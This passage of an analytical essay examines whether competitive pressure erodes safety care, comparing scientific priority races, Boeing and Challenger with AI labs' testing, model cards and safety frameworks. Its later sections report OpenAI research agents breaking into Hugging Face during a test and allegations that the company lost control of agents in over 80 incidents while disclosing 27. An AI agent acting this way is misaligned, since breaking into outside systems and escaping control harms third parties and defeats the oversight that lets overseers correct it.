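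Selective publication could also explain part of this pattern, without anyone hurrying. An ordinary lab may publish a blurry structure of a famous protein but not bother to write up an equally blurry one of an obscure protein. Teams whose job is to share data have less reason to be choosy.

The most awkward result is that structures in a race took five months less than those that weren't, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure people felt. Their sample also includes only the first structure released for each protein, so its raced structures come from the winners, who may have been unusually skilled. Both explanations are plausible, but the result is a reason not to assume that less time always means worse work.

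Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a competing team almost certainly existed, and others read that one almost certainly didn't. Those with a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Yet those with a rival said they would do only 3.4% less checking on average, and 5% to 10% less of the most demanding kinds, such as repeating key experiments. Perhaps they would save time mainly by working longer hours and dropping other projects, or perhaps they were reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Thousands of scientists in other fields answered similarly, and a rival shortened the planned time in every field.

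Competition probably makes scientists less careful, but the loss of care may be much smaller than the gain in speed. For an AI lab, it matters a lot where the saved time comes from. If engineers respond to a rival's launch by working weekends, for example, they may still finish two weeks of testing.

Other biologists later produced improved versions that closed about three quarters of the gap between the rushed structures and those Hill and Stein would expect without racing. However, the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that improved nothing, so the lower end seems more believable.

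### What losing costs, and what scientists fear

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 1,611 races in biology in which both teams had finished before either structure became public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Citations were therefore far from winner-takes-all, with the winner receiving about 56% of the pair's total and the loser 44%.

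They also asked structural biologists what they would expect if a competitor beat them to publication in *Science*.

| | Scientists' expectation | All projects | Projects most like the survey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competitor publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

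Multiplying the chance of losing by the citations lost gives a rough measure of how much competition should worry a scientist with a finished project:

feared loss = 0.27 × 59% ≈ 16% of citations

actual loss = 0.08 × 13.5% ≈ 1% of citations

Even when the comparison is limited to the projects most like the example, scientists feared a loss about fifteen times as large as the one they faced. Some of the difference may come from how losing a race is defined. Hill and Stein count only competitors who solved nearly the same protein, but a scientist might also feel beaten by a paper that overlaps with hers in another way. Losing can also hurt a scientist's later career. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer.

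Still, much of the haste in this field seems to come from people overestimating what they would lose by coming second. Accurate information could reduce that haste without changing anyone's incentives or values. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI labs, though Google's recovery after ChatGPT suggests that they too can survive coming second.

Scientists who knew they had been beaten before they finished spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten afterwards, and tended to add more proteins or more analysis of how the protein works. The teams that carried on may have been unusually determined, but their behaviour suggests that falling behind doesn't always make people reckless. They may have had more reason to be thorough because they could no longer be first.

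### What scientists told focus groups

For *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007), Anderson, Ronning and colleagues held six discussions in 2002 with 51 early- and mid-career scientists at major American universities. The moderators asked about work, ethics and careers, but never explicitly about competition. The scientists repeatedly brought it up themselves, and none of them mentioned a benefit of it.

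One participant described deciding whether to repeat an experiment with a second set of controls. Repeating it would take three more months and delay publication by at least six, during which a bigger lab might publish the same finding without the additional data. The participant saw a fine line between having enough evidence and "going that extra half-meter". The AI engineer faced nearly the same choice over the two weeks. Another scientist admitted publishing a result because the head of department wanted more papers that year. The experiment had worked three times in one week but could not be repeated the next.

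The participants competed mostly for grants and publications, which are partly a matter of money. But Anderson and colleagues found that people also strongly wanted the recognition these bring from respected colleagues. A mid-career scientist said that without a name in the field, "nobody's going to pay diddly-squat attention" to a good idea. In these accounts, working fast therefore brought status, although nobody described losing a colleague's respect for being careful.

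Fifty-one volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and people tend to complain when they discuss work with strangers. Other research gives a milder picture. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports that only four of 53 interviewed scientists said competition for funding could lead to misconduct, and one of those admitted to relying on hearsay. In a larger survey, *The culture of scientific research*, 29% of those who commented on competition's effects mentioned problems such as rushing, less rigorous methods or cutting corners. The findings are compatible, because stopping checks too soon, for example by leaving out a second set of controls, is not usually misconduct.

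### Making second place worth more

Structural biologists once had a norm against racing. Hill and Stein describe how, in the field's early days, a scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone, so the first team could take its time building the model. The norm broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. A professional culture can evidently restrain a race, at least while everyone knows each other and there is plenty of other work to do. Today's AI labs are also few, but nearly all of them are pursuing the same goal.

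Some journals have since tried to weaken the reward for being first. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* promise not to reject a paper just because somebody published a similar one shortly before. The main support for such policies so far is theoretical. In the simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding priority led scientists to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. Giving more credit to the runner-up reduced the harm. So did raising the cost of starting a study, presumably because a scientist who can afford fewer studies has more reason to do each one properly. Faster decisions by journals could backfire by rewarding quick, small studies. (A laboratory game in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* also found that competing players gathered less information.)

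A journal editor can decide to publish a result that came second. AI labs have no equivalent, and customers won't buy a weaker model to reward a company for being careful. But conferences, prize committees and the labs themselves could give equal credit to a result that arrives a few weeks later with better checks. That would help more where researchers compete for prestige, as at the mathematics Olympiad, than where they compete for sales.

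### The 737 MAX

Boeing was competing mainly for sales. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee examined Boeing's internal records and published their findings in September 2020.

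Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011, when American Airlines was about to place a huge order with Airbus, Boeing chose the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

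Airlines wanted a MAX that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more training and certification work. Boeing later persuaded the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. These records connect a competitor, a sum of money and a safety decision, and no witness from an AI lab has connected all three.

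The connection to rivalry is weaker for the most notorious engineering choice, relying on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. The committee's staff attributed this mainly to faulty assumptions. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Engineers make bad assumptions even without competitors, but competition may have made this one harder to correct. In 2019, a Boeing engineer complained that managers had cited cost and the possible need for training when they rejected a system that might have detected false sensor readings.

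In June 2018, before either crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson was worried about how Boeing built the aircraft and did not know that MCAS was dangerous, so we can't say that a pause would have saved anyone. But his case shows a company refusing a specific request to slow down.

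Boeing had enough money at stake to explain all these decisions without any rivalry in the strict sense.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal, and the cold that morning had stiffened the rubber. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA had promised far more flights than it was achieving, and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

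The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, but after years studying NASA's records, she concluded in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Engineers first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for no such damage. They investigated, decided that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Every step was small and documented, and until Challenger, every shuttle returned. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

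The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, attacked the reasoning engineers had used to judge the shuttle's O-rings safe. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily, the bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the engineers don't understand what is happening.

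Schedule pressure alone doesn't explain this history well. Thiokol's engineers, including some who opposed the last flight, had accepted the damage before earlier ones. NASA had also postponed Challenger's launch several times, most recently the day before because of a hatch problem and strong winds, which suggests its managers weren't willing to risk everything to stay on schedule.

The engineers also could not prove their case. They knew the worst leak happened on the coldest launch, at 53°F, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. They had looked mainly at flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer, because all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers had a strong but poorly quantified worry. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said they had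 been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

Vaughan argued that pressure still mattered, because years of tight budgets and schedules had shaped what everyone considered a reasonable risk. By 1986, people could make a dangerous decision without feeling that they were sacrificing safety. This is a more precise account of how a racing norm might work than the usual picture of a manager ordering engineers to skip a test. Suppose an AI lab releases a model after an unclear result on a hacking test, and nothing bad happens. A slightly worse result on the next model then looks normal, and an engineer who asks for a two-week delay has to explain why this model is different, even if nobody mentions a competitor.

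### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The reward for being first is the part of the biologists' experience that applies best to AI. Many AI researchers trained in the same academic system and also work on problems that several teams have identified and want to solve. The biologists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their structures, whereas outsiders can't look up the quality of an AI lab's safety tests.

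Engineers' deference to management also carries over to AI labs. Thiokol's head of engineering opposed the Challenger launch, then changed his mind after a superior told him to put on his management hat. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure. An AI lab's safety team is in a similar position when its employer wants to sell the model, but the team has no regulator to report to.

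Aviation had safety standards developed over decades, and an outside agency had to certify the aircraft and could ground it. Engineers also knew what a jammed stabilizer or a leaking joint could do. An AI engineer often can't say exactly what failure she is looking for, or point to an accepted rule for how much testing is enough. Normalization of deviance also presupposes a standard, and AI labs can change theirs. NASA's engineers had to justify departing from a written design requirement, while an AI lab can rewrite its own safety framework.

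Having fewer protections than Boeing doesn't necessarily make AI labs more careless. The protections at Boeing and NASA also gave people a reason to relax, because they could assume that somebody else had checked. And an AI developer who fears for her own life has a motive for care that a biologist with a blurry image of a protein lacks.

Inquiries also cover cases selected for their bad outcomes. Airbus was under pressure from the same rivalry as Boeing, yet the A320neo had no comparable disaster, and NASA accepted many other departures from its designs that never hurt anyone. The two disasters show how pressure can make people less careful, but not how often it does. The protein data are better for estimating that because they include thousands of ordinary projects. In those projects, competition typically led to a moderately worse structure that somebody later had to redo.

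## Decisions in which speed prevailed

AI labs' own decisions are more direct evidence than comparisons with biologists or aircraft makers, but only a few have become public. In each decision below, a frontier lab shortened its tests, published results late, or loosened a rule or safeguard. The evidence that rivals influenced the decision varies widely. Sometimes a company mentions competitors in its own text, and sometimes staff blame competition, usually anonymously. In other cases the only evidence is the timing.

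| Decision | Date | What gave way | Evidence of a link to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o | May 2024 | Time for safety tests | Unnamed staff, and timing |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Prompt publication of test results | Timing only |
| OpenAI cuts testing from months to days | Reported April 2025 | Time for safety tests | Unnamed staff and testers |
| OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safety requirements | April 2025 | The firmness of a written rule | The company's own text |
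| xAI releases Grok 4 | July 2025 | Publication of test results at launch | Timing only |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | February 2026 | A written rule | The company's own text |
| Anthropic stops requiring business customers to let it store their data | September 2026 | A way of detecting misuse | The company's own forecast, and a former employee |

### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners.

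In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. They said safety staff had nine days for testing, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. These sources described a specific test that a manager shortened because of a competitor, which none of the employees who resigned in protest did.

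The Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the system card, a report on the model's tests and risks published on 8 August, OpenAI rated persuasion a medium risk, which was low enough to permit release. If that rating is right, longer tests would not have changed the decision, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that when it launched the model on 13 May.

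Money doesn't explain this case very well, because OpenAI would probably have lost few customers by testing for two more weeks. It would, however, have lost the chance to upstage Google. This is only weak evidence of rivalry, since publicity also has commercial value.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate its most powerful models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Its new safety framework, published days later, combined automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder.

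OpenAI's answer is at least partly right, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI's record since then is mixed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. This unclear result led OpenAI to run more evaluations, and two weeks later its *Path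 to Astra* announced that the model did reach the threshold.

In November OpenAI published safeguards for models still in development. They include a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Neither the safeguards nor the Astra tests show how long OpenAI now spends testing an ordinary release.

### Late and missing model cards

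Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. It published a short one on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Google said the first release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise about openness it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

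No public statement by Google ties the document's delay to a competitor. The release came a month after Sergey Brin told Google's AI researchers in a memo that the final race to AGI had begun, but the timing doesn't show that the memo caused the delay. The delay could also have had an ordinary administrative cause.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety completely irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a card on 20 August. Once again, only the timing suggests that competition caused the delay. Competition may even have helped to end it, because the loudest critics worked for rival labs. They had an interest in making xAI look bad, but the complaint was accurate, and xAI published cards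 for its next two models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, when it released them.

The gap between a model's release and its card is a crude measure that outsiders can compare across labs.

| Model | Released | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
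| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |

Five releases are too few to reveal a trend, and three of them were included because people complained about them. The delay in publishing a model card is also a better measure of openness than of care, because a lab can test thoroughly and publish late, or test for one rushed week and publish on time. A better study would list every frontier release and check whether labs test for less time, or publish the card later, when a competitor has just launched a model.

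Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A delay like xAI's could now break the law, which gives a lab a reason to publish on time even if its competitors don't.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its safety framework, the policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. When the company revised it in April 2025, it added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to meet four conditions:

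1. confirm that the risks had really changed
2. announce the adjustment publicly
3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the other developer's)

There is a reasonable argument for relaxing a safeguard that a competitor's model lacks. Suppose another company's model gives anyone instructions for making a certain poison. If OpenAI's model refuses, it inconveniences honest chemists but hardly hinders a poisoner, who can use the other model.

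The argument is weaker if several labs rely on it. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and five careful labs are all at 8. A sixth lab then releases a model with safeguards at 2. If the five have clauses like OpenAI's, each might drop to 3 and still be more protective than the sixth. Each could say that it had added little to a danger that already existed. But a criminal who had one poorly guarded model would now have six, and some of the new ones may be far more capable. The least careful lab would have set the standard for everyone, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

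The third condition ought to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations about safeguards, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject those recommendations.

Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded to the clause. It also reports that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. A similar ability had caused trouble with GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the tests to save time.

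The clause is strong evidence of competitive pressure, because OpenAI states openly that a rival's conduct could change its safety requirements. The clause cannot affect a model until OpenAI uses it, and outsiders should find out if that happens, because the company promised to announce any adjustment.

In May 2026, while introducing a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). When OpenAI announced the results for Astra on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version, so the clause was apparently still in force. If OpenAI removed the clause in the rewrite, that would be a small sign that the company no longer wanted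 the option.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which in practice meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready.

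On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with a more limited set of promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. It said that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rule because of what it expected competitors to do.

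Anthropic did keep some duties to delay. For its most capable future models, they amount to this:

| | All close rivals have strong safeguards | At least one close rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No close rivals, so Anthropic must delay until it has a strong safety argument | Not applicable, for the same reason |
| The race is close | Anthropic must delay until its safeguards match theirs | No duty to delay |

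Uncertainty makes delay less likely. For a duty to delay to apply, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that it is ahead, or "strong evidence" that all its close competitors are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. The engineer Roger Boisjoly complained that managers had asked him to prove the Challenger launch unsafe. An Anthropic employee who wanted to invoke the duty to delay would face a similar burden, because they would have to prove facts that other companies keep secret.

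The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that since 2024 it had included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, though Anthropic would also urge the US government to act. OpenAI added its similar clause about rivals later. The 2026 change was mostly to the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

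Anthropic, for example, had committed to protecting future models from theft by hostile states once those models reached certain capabilities. It now recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to do it alone. But it did not remove any existing safeguards, and it still promises to maintain those against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave reasons for the revision besides competition, including slow government action and tests that often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest security measures might also be impossible for any company to achieve without government help. Still, Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

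Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds. They reason that a company unable to build adequate safeguards in time would have had three choices under intense competition: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the footnote to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the second would tempt Anthropic to play down the danger of its models. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

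This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it assumes the company wouldn't have paused. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause was unlikely. If so, the revision mainly exposed an existing weakness, but if they were wrong, Anthropic gave up a promise that might one day have stopped a dangerous model. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing very capable models, neither of which would have slowed it much.

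Even a promise with a loophole can help people inside a company. Anthropic credits its old policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching models. An engineer who wanted two more weeks to finish a safeguard could point to that requirement, and her manager would have to explain why it didn't apply. The new safety goals may still help her, since Anthropic reports publicly on whether it meets them, but the company says they are not hard commitments.

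Other companies may copy the loosening, as they copied the original policy. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Tegmark went further in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, saying that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He blames the companies for resisting laws that would have bound their competitors too. His argument is strongest against a lab that says it can't be careful alone and then opposes rules for everyone. Anthropic has supported some such laws, though Williams and Freund think it does less than its own reasoning requires.

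In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The addition allows Anthropic's leaders to be careful but does not require them to be. They can evidently use that freedom, since Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

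### Thirty days of customer data

Some businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the lab doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and began storing the data for 30 days. It wanted to catch attackers who spread their work over many conversations. An attacker might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each question could look harmless by itself.

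In a risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that its policy of requiring data logs would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to detect misuse without keeping customers' data, and two weeks later Anthropic reversed its policy.

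Anthropic's replacement for its data retention requirement stores the data in a cloud account that the customer controls, where automated systems search it for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that stored their data. It doesn't mention OpenAI. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the old requirement had led companies including Microsoft to restrict their use of the models.

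Zarkesh lists the reversal among safety policies that gave way "in the name of competitive pressures". He had worked at Anthropic until about that time, but he cites press coverage of the decision and describes no internal discussion. The best evidence for his interpretation is Anthropic's own forecast. The company named a safeguard, its cost to the business and the competitor behaviour that would increase that cost. Its main competitor then behaved that way, and Anthropic gave up the safeguard.

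OpenAI's announcement probably didn't inspire the new system, however. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than two weeks. OpenAI's offer may have had more effect on Anthropic's decision to let eligible customers use its models with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic says effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", so for those customers it temporarily gave up a protection that it considered necessary.

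Customers' complaints are hard to separate from competition in this case, because a bank that dislikes a rule has much more bargaining power if another lab offers a similar model without it. This kind of competitive pressure doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to resent OpenAI. If the new system detects misuse as well as the old rule did, the result may even be an improvement, because competition will have given customers more privacy in exchange for a few months of weaker monitoring. But warnings now go to the customer, with no human review by Anthropic's staff, so the system may work better against a thief using a bank's password than against a customer that is itself the attacker.

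### Lawsuits that blame a culture of haste

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. In a statement quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), he said the attack had been predictable and blamed it on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and developing models quickly ahead of safety.

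Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants a court to order changes at the company, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and take away any profits from the alleged conduct.

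No court has yet decided these allegations. In his statement, Bonta also alleges haste without naming a competitor that OpenAI was trying to beat. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs does mention a race in its court complaint against OpenAI, attributing harms from ChatGPT to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". That phrase combines the wish to win with the wish for money, and a court could find against OpenAI without distinguishing between the two motives.

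OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling the company out over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every lab has the problem, an unusual culture at OpenAI is less likely to be the cause. The cause could be competitive pressure on all of them, or that nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably.

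The facts of the incident don't settle whether haste caused it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test. That isn't necessarily a sign of haste, because testers may switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do. Failing to isolate the agents from the internet is harder to excuse, but overconfidence could explain it just as well as haste. Alan Chan of GovAI, whom Gioino quotes, thinks missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some recent incidents, but he doesn't attribute them to competition.

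A trial could produce better evidence. House investigators obtained internal records showing how Boeing's managers weighed pilot training against sales, and a court might obtain similar records from OpenAI. Messages about why the company chose its testing schedule would be useful, especially if they showed what happened when somebody asked for more time.

For now, the evidence for competitive pressure is much stronger than the evidence for a racing norm. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote competitors into their safety rules, so we don't have to guess whether rivals affect those rules. The reports about OpenAI's testing are weaker because they depend on people whom readers can't identify, and the late model cards are weaker still. (The number of cases from each lab is a poor guide to which is most careless. Anthropic appears twice partly because it publishes so much of its reasoning.)

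Written records are bound to favour explanations based on incentives, because executives can defend a decision by pointing to lost customers or careless competitors but are unlikely to write that they wanted to beat somebody they disliked. A safety framework also wouldn't mention an expectation that nobody should ask for two more weeks. Of these cases, the GPT-4o party comes closest to showing such an expectation. OpenAI invited people before the tests had begun, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to delay the launch, though a company can plan a party and still be willing to postpone it.

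## Decisions in which caution prevailed

In 2026, the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up sales or training time without being forced to, so a racing norm does not decide everything. Their reasons are harder to establish than the decisions, because a lab gains from publicizing its restraint and presenting it as principled.

### Mythos, and the delays the government ordered

According to Axios, Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company withheld general access to models of this class until June. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei included the delay in the list of sacrifices he sent Nathan Calvin, though he granted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item.

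Anthropic may have had reasons other than caution to hold the model back. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and a company that sold a tool for breaking into computers might face lawsuits from the victims. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a large model to everyone, which would have reduced the revenue it lost by waiting. But the shortage may not have been why it waited, since a company with a scarce product can usually raise the price and sell to whoever pays most.

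The amount of revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Mythos is unknown. The delay affected sales more than research, because a lab that keeps a model from customers can still use it to write code and help design its successor. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will pass up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it will develop AI more slowly.

Nolan reports that US officials decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models, and made OpenAI delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have matched Anthropic's restraint if officials had left the choice to the company.

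Anthropic also had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. These government-imposed delays are not evidence about a lab's culture, since even a reckless company would have had to obey. They also make later voluntary decisions slightly harder to interpret, because once officials have shown that they will suspend a model, a lab may hold one back to avoid being ordered to.

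### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, though it said in a statement quoted by Nolan that the model "was never intended for public release".

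The pause was probably short. By late August OpenAI was training a model more powerful than any it had released. In early September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, it released GPT-6 Astra.

Fear of liability explains this decision better than it explains Anthropic's. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Several outside experts also thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause. Carrying on as normal would have looked bad in court. But people who have just lost control of their software also have an obvious safety reason to stop and find out why, so both motives lead to the same decision.

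Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This seems to have been a second pause, though they may have been dating the first one loosely. The competitive harm is hard to see from outside. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge improvement in OpenAI's underlying models between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further one in the next internal model. OpenAI evidently remained competitive, though it might have been further ahead without the pauses.

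For roughly four months, Anthropic agreed with OpenAI about the danger while continuing to compete with it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic promised that month to let in outside evaluators, but it did not delay a training run until November.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

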